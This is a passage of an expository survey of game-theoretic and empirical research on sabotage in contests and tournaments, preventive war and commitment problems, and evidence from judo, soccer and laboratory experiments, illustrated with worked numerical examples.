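This is a judgement about how people coordinate. Comparing payoffs does not settle it, because each player expects 27 in both equilibria. Laboratory contests described by Chowdhury and Gürtler give it some support, since players who led before the final round suffered more sabotage. The disagreement is about early work, as nobody sabotages before the last round in either equilibrium.

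### When the players would not wait

Gürtler and Münster list four assumptions behind the absence of sabotage in the first round. Changing them does not always lead to early sabotage, since some mainly affect the incentive to work.

Rivals hold their attacks until the last round only when there is a single prize for the winner. Jack Welch, the former chief executive of General Electric, favoured a different system, in which the worst performers lost their jobs. If only the last-placed player loses out, sabotaging the leader may be pointless, while sabotaging someone near the bottom may save one's own job. A lead would then tend to protect a player instead of exposing her to attack, which gives her a reason to work early.

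There also have to be at least three players. With two, both work and sabotage in both rounds. In the example, a player who is level before the last round expects 42, one who is a step ahead expects 87, and one who is a step behind expects 0. Sabotage in the first round raises a player's payoff after costs from 42 to 84 if her rival does not sabotage, and from 0 to 39 if her rival does, so she should attack either way. A third player changes this because whoever takes the lead becomes a target for both of the others.

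The assumption that nobody can get out of reach matters most for early work. If one round of work could put a player three steps ahead, a player whose rivals stayed idle could win the whole 90 by working, so everyone staying idle would no longer be an equilibrium. In the example, even a two-step advance would be enough, since a two-step lead over two tied rivals is worth 42 and staying idle is worth 27. A safe lead is harder to build when sabotage is easier and more effective. Gürtler and Münster leave open what happens when a player can get out of reach only at a high cost.

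Finally, the players have to see the standings after the first round. Otherwise they do not know whom to attack, and Gürtler and Münster conclude that everyone then has a reason to work early. Münster makes a related point about companies, where people on separate promotion tracks know less about one another and so are less able to single out their strongest rival.

Early sabotage can also return when the standings are hidden, although Gürtler and Münster do not discuss this. Suppose each player in the example works in both rounds, sabotaging one rival in the first and the other in the last. All three finish level. Anyone who skips an attack leaves a rival one step ahead of her and loses, so this is an equilibrium, and each player expects 24 instead of 27. When the standings are visible, the players can wait because they can still respond to whoever gets ahead.

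### What makes an early attack pay

In both the tournament and the race, an early attack benefits the attacker when it changes whom they will face at the end and the other players cannot reverse that change. The table compares the three-player race with visible standings to the tournament whose semi-finals pair player 1 with player 3 and player 2 with player 4.

| Feature | Elimination tournament | Multi-round race | An early attack pays when… |
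|---|---|---|---|
| Falling behind in the first round | The loser is out | The player continues from further back | the victim cannot recover |
| Sabotage in the last round | Impossible | Possible, and usually aimed at a leader | waiting would lose the chance to attack, or later attacks cannot do the same job |
| Opponents in the last round | One | Two, or effectively one if the third is out of reach | it replaces or removes a dangerous opponent |
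| Early attacker | The strongest player | Both leaders, if the third player is one step behind | the attacker is well placed to win afterwards |
| Early target | The second-strongest player | The player in last place | the target would otherwise be a serious threat in the last round |
| Others who benefit | The attacker's semi-final opponent, who now fights harder | The other leader, who may leave the attack to her | the attacker keeps enough of the gain to cover the cost |
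| Case with no early sabotage | Players 1 and 2 meet in one semi-final, 3 and 4 in the other | All three players start level | the gain survives the competition that follows |

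## What do the other players do when they expect sabotage?

In both the tournament and the race, an early attack also helps players who took no part in it, so they may prefer to wait for someone else to attack. A likely target can respond by hiding her strength, giving up her lead or staying out of the contest.

### Why bystanders let someone else pay

Suppose n equally strong players compete for one prize, and each player's chance of winning is her share of the total effort. If efforts stay fixed, removing one rival raises every other player's chance from 1/n to 1/(n − 1), a gain of

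1/(n − 1) − 1/n = 1/(n(n − 1)).

The attacker's chance of winning rises by 1/2 with two players, 1/6 with three and 1/12 with four, because the attacker shares the victim's lost chance equally with any bystanders.

With three players and a prize of 90, removing one rival is worth 15 to each of the other two. If the attack costs 20, neither will attack, although their combined gain of 30 would exceed the cost. If it costs 10, each would attack if she were sure the other would not, but the attacker would gain 5 after costs while the bystander would gain 15.

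If both have to decide at the same time, in one equilibrium each attacks with probability one-third. A player who waits then expects to earn a third of 15, or 5, the same as one who attacks. The target escapes 44 percent of the time. With four players, and an attack that again costs two-thirds of what the attacker gains from it, the target escapes 54 percent of the time.

Free riding gets worse if the survivors can adjust their efforts, because they then compete harder with each other. In the standard equilibrium of this contest, each player expects V/n², where V is the prize and n is the number of players. With a prize of 90, removing one of three players is worth 12.5 to each survivor, compared with 15 if efforts are fixed. Removing one of four is worth 4.4, compared with 7.5.

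In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, Konrad (2000) studied this problem in lobbying, where an interest group can promote its own project or damage a particular rival's. He concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it occurs mainly when there are few contestants. Without sabotage, adding contestants normally raises total effort. Amegashie explains that this need not hold when sabotage is possible, because each new contestant also weakens the others' reasons to attack.

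Free riding matters less when one player can attack everyone. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) gives a general formula for the gain from an attack. If a player contributes v to a total of S, and an attack reduces that total by b, her chance of winning rises by bv/(S(S − b)). Each further attack raises her chance by more than the one before, because the remaining total is smaller. With four equal players and fixed efforts, the first removal raises it by 1/12, the second by 1/6 and the third by 1/2. If the prize is 90 and each removal costs 20, removing one rival loses money, but removing all three gains 67.5 for a cost of 60.

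There is little evidence on whether larger contests have less sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler report an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch in which the number of contestants did not affect the amount of sabotage. But sabotage in that experiment reduced the output of all opponents at once, so no bystander could benefit.

When several players would benefit from the same attack, the one with the most at stake may pay for all of it. In *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, Baik and Lee (2025) consider two regions competing to host an airport. Some residents want the airport, while others would suffer from the noise and traffic and can spend money to spoil their own region's bid. In the equilibrium with sabotage, in each region only the resident with the most to lose spends anything.

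Suppose the airport would cost one resident 50 and her neighbour 20. The first resident spends on sabotage until one more unit of money would reduce her expected loss by exactly one unit. That extra unit would reduce her neighbour's expected loss by only 0.4, so the neighbour pays nothing. This result requires every unit of sabotage to cost the same. If each unit cost more than the last, the neighbour might contribute too. Baik and Lee's residents also sabotage their own side, so the model shows how saboteurs divide the cost but not which rival they would choose.

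### Who attacks whom

Bystanders also have to guess whom the others will attack. In Münster's one-round contest, the equilibrium determines how much sabotage each player carries out and how much each suffers, but not who attacks whom.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla each carry out 6 units of sabotage and suffer 6. They could each aim 3 units at each rival. Alternatively, Ann could aim 5 at Bob and 1 at Carla, Bob 5 at Carla and 1 at Ann, and Carla 5 at Ann and 1 at Bob. Both patterns are equilibria. But if a misunderstanding leads Bob to follow the second pattern while Ann and Carla follow the first, Carla suffers 8 units and Ann only 4, even though Carla is no stronger than the others.

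Attackers also consider how easily they can hurt each rival. Münster gives the example of new employees, who depend on colleagues for information and are therefore easy to sabotage. In his interior equilibrium, players who are easier to hurt win less often, whatever their productive ability. A player may therefore gain more from protecting herself than from becoming better at her job. Chowdhury and Gürtler noted in 2015 that economists had not studied defenses against sabotage or their effects on welfare.

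### Hiding one's ability

*Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (Ishida, 2012) studies two employees who compete for a prize in each of two periods. Each is strong or weak, and only that employee knows which. In each period an employee can work, sabotage the other or do nothing. The employer sees only a noisy measure of output and rewards whoever seems to have done better. The employees see each other's true productivity, but not how much of it comes from talent rather than work.

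The following numbers are an illustration that fits Ishida's assumptions:

| Employee | Productivity when working | Productivity when idle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8 | 3 |
| Weak | 3 | 1 |

Sabotage cancels the effect of the rival's work, so it reduces a strong employee's productivity from 8 to 3 but a weak one's only from 3 to 1. Luck also matters, so an employee who is ahead by 2 wins 60 percent of the time, one ahead by 5 wins 73 percent, and one ahead by 7 wins 80 percent.

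When a weak employee faces a strong one who works, she has a 27 percent chance of winning if she also works and a 40 percent chance if she sabotages. Against another weak employee, her chance is 50 percent whether she works or sabotages. Since sabotage costs more than work, it is worthwhile only against a strong rival.

A strong employee who works in the first period produces 8 and reveals her ability. If she stays idle, she produces 3, the same as a weak employee who works, so her rival learns nothing.

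Suppose the prizes are 50 in the first period and 120 in the second. Work costs 4, sabotage costs 7.5, and each employee thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is strong. By working in the first period, a strong employee would raise her chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent. This would add 11.5 to her expected winnings, or 7.5 after the cost of work. But a weak rival would then sabotage her in the second period, reducing her chance of winning the larger prize from 73 to 60 percent. Since her rival is weak with 80 percent probability, her expected loss is about 12.5. She therefore stays idle in the first period and works in the second, when she no longer has to worry about later sabotage.

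A strong employee hides her strength only if most of the reward comes late. If the first prize were 80, working immediately would gain her 14.4, and she would accept the risk of being a target. Her rival must also start out fairly confident that she is weak. If a weak rival who has learned nothing sees more than about a 22 percent chance that she is strong, the rival will attack anyway, so hiding achieves nothing.

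The most restrictive assumption is that a strong employee who is idle looks exactly like a weak one who is working. If colleagues could also see how hard she worked, they could infer from an idle employee's decent results that she is strong.

Ishida compares this behaviour to the ratchet effect, in which workers produce less than they could because their manager would raise their targets after a good month. In Gürtler and Münster's race, all three players hold back early because a lead attracts attacks, whereas in Ishida's model only the strong players do.

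An employer can remove the reason to hide by putting most of the reward in the first period. The small second prize makes sabotage unattractive, but it also leads weak employees to give up in that period. Nobody commits sabotage under either arrangement, so a lack of recorded attacks would not show the threat was harmless. Ishida also notes that a strong employee may have less reason to hide if she can show good results and then leave for another firm.

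### Helping rivals and harming oneself

*Rational self-sabotage* (Gürtler and Münster, 2013) studies a contest over several rounds in which players can work, help their rivals or sabotage them. Sabotage reduces the victim's output and causes psychological harm. The leader suffers the most sabotage in the last round, so in earlier rounds players help their rivals and even sabotage themselves.

This depends on the psychological harm of being attacked. In Gürtler and Münster's earlier general model, a lead that later attacks cancel leaves the leader no worse off, so nobody would sacrifice anything to get rid of it. If being attacked is also painful in itself, a leader wins no more often than her rivals but suffers more.

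In the earlier example of Ann, Bob and Carla, Ann suffers 8 units of sabotage if she starts the last round with a lead of 3. She suffers only 5 if she has helped Bob gain that lead instead, and 4 if she has set herself back by 3. She wins a third of the time in every case, so she would give something up to avoid the lead. But Bob and Carla have the same incentive. If all three set themselves back by 3, none of them benefits, because they are level again and each still suffers 6 units.

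As in the earlier model, the argument requires that no player be certain to win before the last round, because such a player would have no attacks to fear. It also applies most naturally to people. Companies don't have feelings, but repair bills could have a similar effect to hurt feelings if an attack cost the company money without changing its chance of winning.

Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Kräkel in which a player may help her opponent to save herself effort, rather than to avoid becoming a target. A close contest forces both players to work hard, and helping the opponent can make the contest less even.

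### Staying out of the contest

Münster finds that the most able players may not enter. In his interior equilibrium, all players have the same chance of winning, so greater ability brings no extra benefit. An able player still works harder than the others because each unit of work is less of a burden to her, and her total burden may be greater than theirs.

Suppose Ann's cost of doing x units of work and s units of sabotage is (x² + s²)/2, while Bob's and Carla's costs are 1.5 times as high. The prize is 90, and when the players are level, one more unit of output raises a player's chance of winning by 1/15. In Münster's model, their choices are then as follows:

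| Player | Work | Sabotage carried out | Sabotage suffered | Total cost | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 3 | 3.7 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| Bob | 4 | 2 | 1.7 | 15 | 15 |
| Carla | 4 | 2 | 1.7 | 15 | 15 |

Each player wins a third of the time, so each has an expected prize of 30. Ann is the most able but has the lowest expected payoff. If all three could earn 10 elsewhere, she would stay out and the organiser would have to choose between Bob and Carla.

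This result depends on how quickly costs rise. With the squared costs in the example, Ann works so much more because of her lower unit cost that her total cost is higher. If costs rose steeply enough, she would work only slightly more than the others and would benefit from her lower unit cost. Münster shows that ability has no effect on the payoff if the cost of work grows exponentially and each unit of work adds one unit of output. For the chances to be equal, Ann must also not be too far ahead of the others.

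An organiser could still attract Ann by paying everyone to take part, but Bob and Carla would then receive more than they needed to enter. Amegashie suggests that insults and character assassination have a similar effect in countries where they dominate politics, leaving mostly people with poor alternatives as politicians. He describes his evidence for this as anecdotal.

### Punishing saboteurs

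An organiser can also reduce sabotage by punishing it. *Punishment for sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Klunover, 2023) adds an organiser to Gürtler and Münster's two-round race with three players. She can punish only one saboteur, in only one round. Klunover finds that she should wait until the second round, even if she could punish more than one player in the first. He suggests that a manager with limited authority should ignore sabotage by employees early in their careers and punish it when they are close to promotion.

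Waiting until after the first round to punish sabotage makes sense when players start level, because no one attacks in the first round. But if two leaders start one step ahead of a third player, an organiser who waited would do nothing to stop the leaders from putting that player out of contention.

Victims can also punish saboteurs themselves. Laboratory experiments reviewed in Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey found that the threat of retaliation deters sabotage. This works only if the victim knows who attacked her and meets the attacker again. In an elimination tournament, an early attack may remove the victim before she can respond. Retaliation can also provoke further retaliation and leave everyone worse off.

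A third option is to take the prize away from a saboteur and give it to another contestant. Curry and Mongrain studied this policy for cheating, and Chowdhury and Gürtler applied the same reasoning to sabotage. A player who stays honest might receive the prize if the winner is disqualified, a chance she would lose if she were caught sabotaging someone.

### Choosing a target when strong players hide

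If strong players hide, visible strength becomes a poor guide to whom to attack. In the illustration of Ishida's model, strong and weak employees both produce 3 in the first period, so a would-be attacker learns nothing from the record and still thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her rival is strong. In a contest where players sabotage themselves, a player in last place may have chosen to be there. If able players stay out of the contest, the strongest potential rival may not appear in the standings.

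The attacker could sabotage her rival without knowing the rival's type. Sabotage is worth 15.6 more to her than work if the rival is strong, and the chance of that is 20 percent, so the expected gain is 3.1. Sabotage costs 3.5 more than work, so she does not attack. If sabotage cost 7 instead of 7.5, the difference would be only 3 and she would attack, even though there would be an 80 percent chance that her rival was as weak as she is.

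However, a strong employee who expected such an attack would have no reason to hide her ability. She would face sabotage in the second period either way, so she would work openly in the first and her results would show how strong she was. In this model, apparent strength is therefore misleading only when sabotage is worth using against a rival known to be strong but not against one merely suspected of it.

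## Is it better to attack early or to wait until the threat is clear?

The attacker in Ishida's model must decide whether to attack when she believes there is a 20 percent chance that her rival is strong, and she cannot attack later. Many attackers can wait to see whether a rival becomes a threat. Waiting lets them avoid attacking rivals who would never have mattered, but a late attack may take more effort and succeed less often.

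### What waiting saves and what it costs

The following example is an illustration, not a published model. An incumbent faces a challenger that will become dominant with probability q, in which case the incumbent loses L. The incumbent can attack early, at a cost of c1, and stop the challenger with probability s1. Or it can wait until it knows whether the threat is real and attack only if it is, at a cost of c2, and succeed with probability s2. It can attack only once.

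The incumbent's expected loss is:

- c1 + q(1 − s1)L if it attacks early;
- q(c2 + (1 − s2)L) if it waits.

When a late attack is worth making (s2 × L is greater than c2), attacking early is better if

q > c1 / (c2 + (s1 − s2)L).

Let L be 100, c1 be 10, s1 be 0.8 and c2 be 20. The threshold then depends on how well a late attack works:

| Chance that a late attack works | Saved by waiting if the challenger is harmless | Lost by waiting if the threat is real | Attack early if q exceeds |
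|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 10 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 10 | 60 | 0.14 |

If the challenger is harmless, waiting saves the 10 that an early attack would waste. If the threat is real, waiting means spending 10 more on the attack and losing 1 for every percentage point by which the chance of success has fallen.

A low threshold leads to many wasted attacks. An incumbent that attacks when a challenger's chance of becoming dominant is just over one in seven will usually hit one that never would have, but attacking is still the right choice given the incumbent's costs.

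If late attacks work less than 20 percent of the time, they are not worth making, and the incumbent has to choose between attacking early and never attacking. It should attack early if q exceeds c1/(s1 × L), which is 0.125. The incumbent faces this choice when a challenger will be out of reach by the time its strength is clear.

Uncertainty about which challenger is the threat also favours waiting. In the middle row of the table, where the threshold is 0.25, an incumbent facing a single challenger with a 40 percent chance of becoming dominant expects to lose 18 if it attacks early and 24 if it waits. If the 40 percent is instead split equally between two challengers, only one of which can become dominant, each has a 20 percent chance, which is below the threshold. With one attack allowed on each, attacking both early gives an expected loss of 28, because the incumbent needs two attacks to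 address the same total risk, while waiting still gives 24.

The example also assumes that stopping one challenger does not help the other. If it did, attacking only one of them early would achieve even less.

A threat rarely becomes clear all at once. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes how British views of Germany changed in the late 1930s. After Germany annexed Austria, the senior official at the Foreign Office was prepared to believe that this was a first step in an expansion eastwards, but he warned against assuming so. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became increasingly confident that they faced an adversary they were unwilling to satisfy, and what they had learned made war more likely.

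### Why the two sides do not strike a deal

An attack destroys value, so both sides could in principle be better off avoiding it and sharing what it would have destroyed. The challenger could promise restraint once it is strong, and the incumbent could agree not to attack.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why a rising state's promise not to use its future strength may be worthless, which is known as the commitment problem. In the model, the rising state makes a demand in each period, and a declining state either accepts it or goes to war. Both know how strong each side is now and will be later. Once the rising state is stronger, it will demand as much as its new strength allows, because nobody can hold it to an earlier promise. Until then, it can at most concede everything. If the coming shift in power is too large relative to the harm war would do to the declining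 state, even that won't stop the declining state from attacking first.

The declining state may fear the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack, so L in the illustration can stand for bad terms as well as for defeat. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans at Austria-Hungary's expense. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise would not have been credible because Austria-Hungary would later have had to accept a bolder policy.

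Fearon identifies two ways to avoid an early attack. The rising state can give up some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals gain territory in compensation. The other would be for the declining state to commit to fighting later rather than accept worse terms. Its bargaining power would then not fall, so it would have no need to attack now.

Powell gives a general condition for bargaining to fail. Two states divide a pie of size 1 in each period, and δ is the weight they give to the next period relative to the current one. The whole series of pies is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). By fighting at time t, the rising state can secure M1(t) and the declining state can secure M2(t). Their sum is less than B because fighting destroys part of the pie.

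The rising state can offer the whole of the current pie. From the next period on, it can credibly offer only what remains after taking what it could then win by force. Its best credible offer is therefore

1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)].

If this is less than M2(t), the declining state fights. Rearranging gives Powell's condition:

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)].

The two states fail to reach a deal when the rising state's power grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states would save by not fighting.

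For example, suppose δ is 0.9, so that B is 10, and fighting destroys 20 percent of the pie. The rising state would win a war 30 percent of the time now and 70 percent of the time from the next period on. War now is worth 2.4 to the rising state and 5.6 to the declining state. The left side of the condition is 2.64 and the right side is 2, so the declining state attacks. Both states would prefer a permanent split of 35 percent to the rising state and 65 percent to the declining state, which would be worth 3.5 and 6.5. But from the next period on, the rising state could get 56 percent of the pie by fighting, so it would no longer accept 35 percent. The best offer it can credibly make is worth only 4.96 to the declining state, less than the 5.6 from war.

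The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning grew by 10 percentage points a period for four periods, the rising state could concede everything in the meantime. Those concessions would be worth about 6.3 to the declining state, more than the 5.6 it could get by fighting.

When both states care almost as much about the future as the present, Powell's condition for preventive war becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the disputed prize that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys 20 percent, the increase has to be more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys only 5 percent, just over 5 points is enough. Sabotage usually destroys much less than war, which would make deals harder to reach. But Powell's model assumes that war settles the dispute for good, while sabotage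 often only delays the victim.

Powell also describes a reason to attack that does not depend on a shift in power. A state that waits may have to pay for enough forces to deter its rival indefinitely, and this can cost more than trying to remove the threat. The illustration leaves out this expense, so it may understate the cost of waiting.

### When nobody knows how soon the challenger will succeed

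In Fearon's and Powell's models, both sides know when power will shift. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, make the timing uncertain. One state has a new weapon, and the other has a program to acquire it. Both know that the program exists, how much the weapon would change the balance of power, and how likely the program is to succeed in the next period, but not when it will succeed.

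The armed state attacks only if the shift in power would be larger than the two sides' combined losses from war and the rival's weapons program is likely enough to succeed. Suppose the armed state would win a war 80 percent of the time now, but only 50 percent once both sides have the weapon. War would reduce each side's payoff by 5 percent of the stake in every later period, and δ is 0.95. In Bas and Coe's formula, the armed state then attacks if the program's chance of success is above about 6.6 percent per period. Below that, it expects to keep its monopoly for more than 15 periods and prefers to wait.

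A program's chance of success usually rises as it makes progress. Bas and Coe show that the case for attacking then grows stronger over time, so the armed state may put off war until success looks close. But the challenger may get lucky and succeed while the armed state is still waiting. Bas and Coe suggest this may help explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear program before the first Soviet test in 1949, which came years earlier than American intelligence expected.

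Waiting is attractive in this model partly because a late attack works as well as an early one, as long as it comes in time. If a program became harder to destroy as it matured, perhaps because its facilities were spread out or underground, there would be more reason to attack early.

The challenger benefits from hiding its progress. If the armed state could see everything, it could wait to attack until the program was about to succeed. If it sees little, it has to treat success as possible in any of many periods, so no single period looks urgent. The challenger can't reassure the armed state by announcing that progress is slow, because it would say so whether or not it was true. Inspections could make the announcement believable.

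Bas and Coe also find that a war can start before either side has the weapon. Suppose two equally strong states both want the weapon. State A has a 10 percent chance of getting it in the next period, and state B has a 30 percent chance. If only one state gets it, that state's chance of winning a war rises from 50 to 80 percent. On average, A's chance of winning would then fall by 6 percentage points. With the same costs as before, A attacks immediately. If both states had the same chance of getting the weapon, the expected shift would be zero and neither would attack.

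A's decision depends partly on what would happen later. In this example, whichever state got the weapon first would attack the other to protect its monopoly, so A can expect little peace. Such early wars are less likely when nobody knows what the next technology will be, because most new technologies change the balance of power only slightly.

An attack in this model may hit a program that would not have succeeded for decades, but the attacker has judged the odds correctly. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, allow for misjudgements. A challenger chooses whether to invest in a nuclear program, and another state, the observer, sees its efforts and progress only imperfectly. If the two reach no deal, the observer watches and attacks when the weapon seems imminent. It may attack because it wrongly believes that success is close, or be surprised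 by the weapon because the program advanced unnoticed. In Bas and Coe's model, the two states settle on new terms without war once the challenger has the weapon, so any attack has to come before then.

In later work, Bas and Coe examine deals to stop such a program. A deal is possible only if the alternative is damaging conflict, and is most likely either early, when the program is rudimentary, or late, when the program seems close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, but the observer can enforce them by threatening immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A challenger that expects a generous late offer will turn down an early one, so waiting for the threat to become clear can also increase the concessions needed for a settlement.

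### When the attacker cannot tell whether there is a program

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies an earlier stage, when the attacker does not know whether the target is arming. The target first decides whether to invest in new weapons. The attacker then receives a signal that sometimes reveals an investment but never gives a false alarm, and decides whether to attack before any new weapons are ready.

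Suppose arming costs the target 10 and would shift 40 from the attacker to the target. An attack would prevent the shift but cost the attacker 20. If the signal reveals arming at least 75 percent of the time, the target has at most a one-in-four chance of gaining the 40. That chance is worth at most 10, which is no more than arming costs, so the target does not arm and nobody attacks.

When detection is less reliable, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the target never armed, the attacker would take the absence of a signal as reassurance, and the target could safely arm. If it always armed, the attacker would always attack, and arming would be pointless. In equilibrium both randomise. Debs and Monteiro's formulas give the following results for the example:

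| Chance of detecting an investment | Target arms | Attacker attacks | Share of attacks on a target that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 72% | 42% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | No attacks |

As detection improves, attacks become less frequent and less often mistaken, but the target also arms more often until detection reaches 75 percent. The attacker loses half as much by attacking as it would lose to a newly armed target, so if it sees no signal, it is indifferent between attacking and waiting when it believes there is a 50 percent chance that the target is arming. Better detection makes the absence of a signal stronger evidence that the target is not arming, so the target can arm more often before the attacker's suspicion reaches 50 percent.

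All the mistaken attacks happen when the attacker has seen nothing. Real intelligence can also produce false alarms, which would cause further mistaken attacks.

Bas and Coe seem to disagree with Debs and Monteiro about secrecy. In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, hiding a program's progress makes an attack less likely, while in Debs and Monteiro's, poor visibility causes attacks that better detection would prevent. The results differ because Bas and Coe assume a program is already under way, when visibility helps the attacker choose its moment. Before a program starts, a high chance of detection can persuade the target not to begin.

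Debs and Monteiro also analyse a longer game in which an attack delays the target for a limited number of periods. Suppose δ is 0.9, the discounted loss from the target's new strength is 9 a period, and the loss from attacking is 30. An attack that delays the target by two periods is not worthwhile, but one that delays it by three can be. Deals are difficult here too. The attacker could make concessions to persuade the target not to arm, but an attack becomes more attractive if it would avoid them.

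### Does an early attack create the hostility it fears?

The calculation so far assumes that an early attack on a harmless challenger wastes only the cost of the attack, but it may also turn the challenger into an enemy. In the illustration, early attacks fail 20 percent of the time. If half of the harmless challengers that survive become full threats in response, the expected cost of attacking a harmless challenger rises from 10 to 20, and the threshold in the middle row rises from 0.25 to 0.40. If all of them do, the threshold rises to 0.50.

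The models of preventive war do not show how large this effect is, because they exclude it by assumption. In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, the game ends with the war. In Debs and Monteiro's longer game, a target that recovers from an attack faces the same choices as before and bears no grudge.

In Fearon's model of preventive war, the declining state attacks because it expects worse terms later, and being friendlier now would not change that. Both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and would like to avoid the costs of war. In the familiar account of an arms spiral, by contrast, states become suspicious because they cannot be sure of each other's motives, so an attack can confirm fears that were unfounded.

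This reply is convincing when the challenger's rise is close to certain. It is much weaker when q is low, because the victim would then probably never have gained the power to demand better terms. Fearon himself says that uncertainty about intentions matters and can make commitment problems worse.

The threat of attack can also discourage a challenger from arming. In Debs and Monteiro's example, when detection is reliable, the challenger stays unarmed because it expects an attack if it arms and peace if it does not. If the incumbent also attacks without evidence, staying unarmed protects the challenger less. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of Bas and Coe's 2016 paper, warns that better intelligence, stronger attack capabilities and sabotage of nuclear programs can all have unintended effects, and that a policy meant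 to discourage some states from seeking nuclear weapons may encourage others.

Limited containment is a middle course between attacking and doing nothing. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state's goals conflict with its own. Containment of this kind reduces the rising state's incentive to fake cooperation, so cooperation becomes a more credible sign of good intentions. The declining state learns enough from this behaviour to decide against preventive war, even when the shift in power is large. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that their goals are incompatible.

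## Do people sabotage future rivals in experiments, sport and elections?

There is good evidence that people sabotage their current opponent, and some evidence that they sabotage whoever is ahead. Evidence on attacks against rivals the attacker has not yet faced is much scarcer, and most of it comes from American elections. Several campaigns there left a clear record of their aims, but it is harder to tell whether they succeeded.

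The gap exists because sabotage of future rivals is hard to observe. Saboteurs usually hide what they do, and Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies of sabotage outside sport. Referees record fouls, but a player can foul only someone in the same match, so sports records provide good evidence on sabotage of current opponents but little on sabotage of future rivals.

### The opponent in front

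In *Sabotage in tournaments*, Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) studied all 1,422 fights at the judo world championships of 2007 and 2009. Judo referees give a penalty called a shido for minor offences such as bending back an opponent's finger or being too defensive. Balafoutas and colleagues count these offences as sabotage because they obstruct the opponent's attack without adding to the offender's score.

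Until the end of 2008, a judo fighter's first shido, a minor penalty, gave the opponent the lowest possible score. From 2009 it brought only a warning, so a fighter could commit a first act of sabotage without giving the opponent a score. The share of fighters with no shido fell from 66 to 42 percent, and the average number per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99. The average time to a fighter's first shido fell from 139 to 107 seconds. The average number of shidos had been falling between 2003 and 2007, so a long-term trend does not explain the increase.

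The share of fighters with two or more penalties also rose, from 10 to 30 percent, although the consequences of second and later penalties had not changed. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters who use up the first penalty early, when it brings only a warning, may then keep breaking the rules as the fight requires. Referees may also have given the first penalty more readily after its consequences were reduced.

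Weaker fighters committed more of these offences, and stronger fighters were more often the victims. The opponent's ability mattered more than the fighter's own, though both relationships were weak (correlations of 0.15 and −0.04). Weaker fighters may commit some of these offences without choosing to sabotage, because a fighter under attack from someone much better has to defend more, and excessive defending is an offence.

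*Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants* (Deutscher, Frick and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar pattern in German professional soccer. An earlier conference paper with almost the same title, by Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues, covers 765 matches from the 2005/06 to 2007/08 seasons. They used betting odds to identify the favourite, successful tackles to measure productive effort and fouls to measure sabotage. Favourites relied more on tackles, and underdogs more on fouls. This distinction slightly understates sabotage by favourites, since a tackle also stops an opponent's attack.

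In both sports the abler side suffers more sabotage, as in the one-round models, but for a different reason. A judo fighter has only one possible victim, so she isn't choosing the most dangerous of several rivals. Deutscher and colleagues argue that weaker contestants gain less from productive effort and use sabotage as a substitute. These studies therefore cannot show whether someone with three rivals would target the best of them.

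Studies of sport and laboratory experiments show that players respond to costs and prizes. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's *Sabotage in Tournaments* found that when Spanish soccer raised the reward for a win from two league points to three, teams attacked more but also committed more sabotage. The study compared the same teams' behaviour in a competition whose rules had not changed. The number of goals stayed about the same. In the laboratory, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) found that a wider gap between the winner's and loser's pay also increased both effort and sabotage.

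### Whoever is ahead

*Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, 2013) is the main laboratory test of attacks on leaders. Three people competed over more than one round, and players who led going into the final round were sabotaged more than the others. This prospect made people less willing to work early on. Productive effort rose when the organiser concealed the interim standings.

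This finding supports two parts of the race model in which rivals hold their attacks until the last round: players attack whoever is ahead, and they see an early lead as a liability. But the leader in the experiment is already competing against both other players and is visibly ahead, so an attack on her is a reaction to a lead, not an attempt to prevent one.

Hiding the standings could also bring back sabotage in the first round, as in the three-player example, so an organiser would want to check for sabotage as well as greater effort.

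Evidence from professionals is mixed. In *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments*, Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2017) studied professional teams competing over two stages. Existing theory predicted that a team with an early lead would try harder because it was closer to the prize and would sabotage its rival to protect the lead, while a team that was behind would take more risks. The data supported none of these predictions.

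That result does not contradict the laboratory study, which found attacks on leaders rather than by them. It is harder to reconcile with a Spanish soccer study by Corral and colleagues, which Chowdhury and Gürtler describe. After the reward for a win rose to three points, winning teams became more likely to have a player sent off, which Corral and colleagues interpret as sabotage to protect a lead. Sendings-off are rare and a crude measure of intent, so the disagreement is hard to settle from these two studies.

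### Sabotage with nothing to gain

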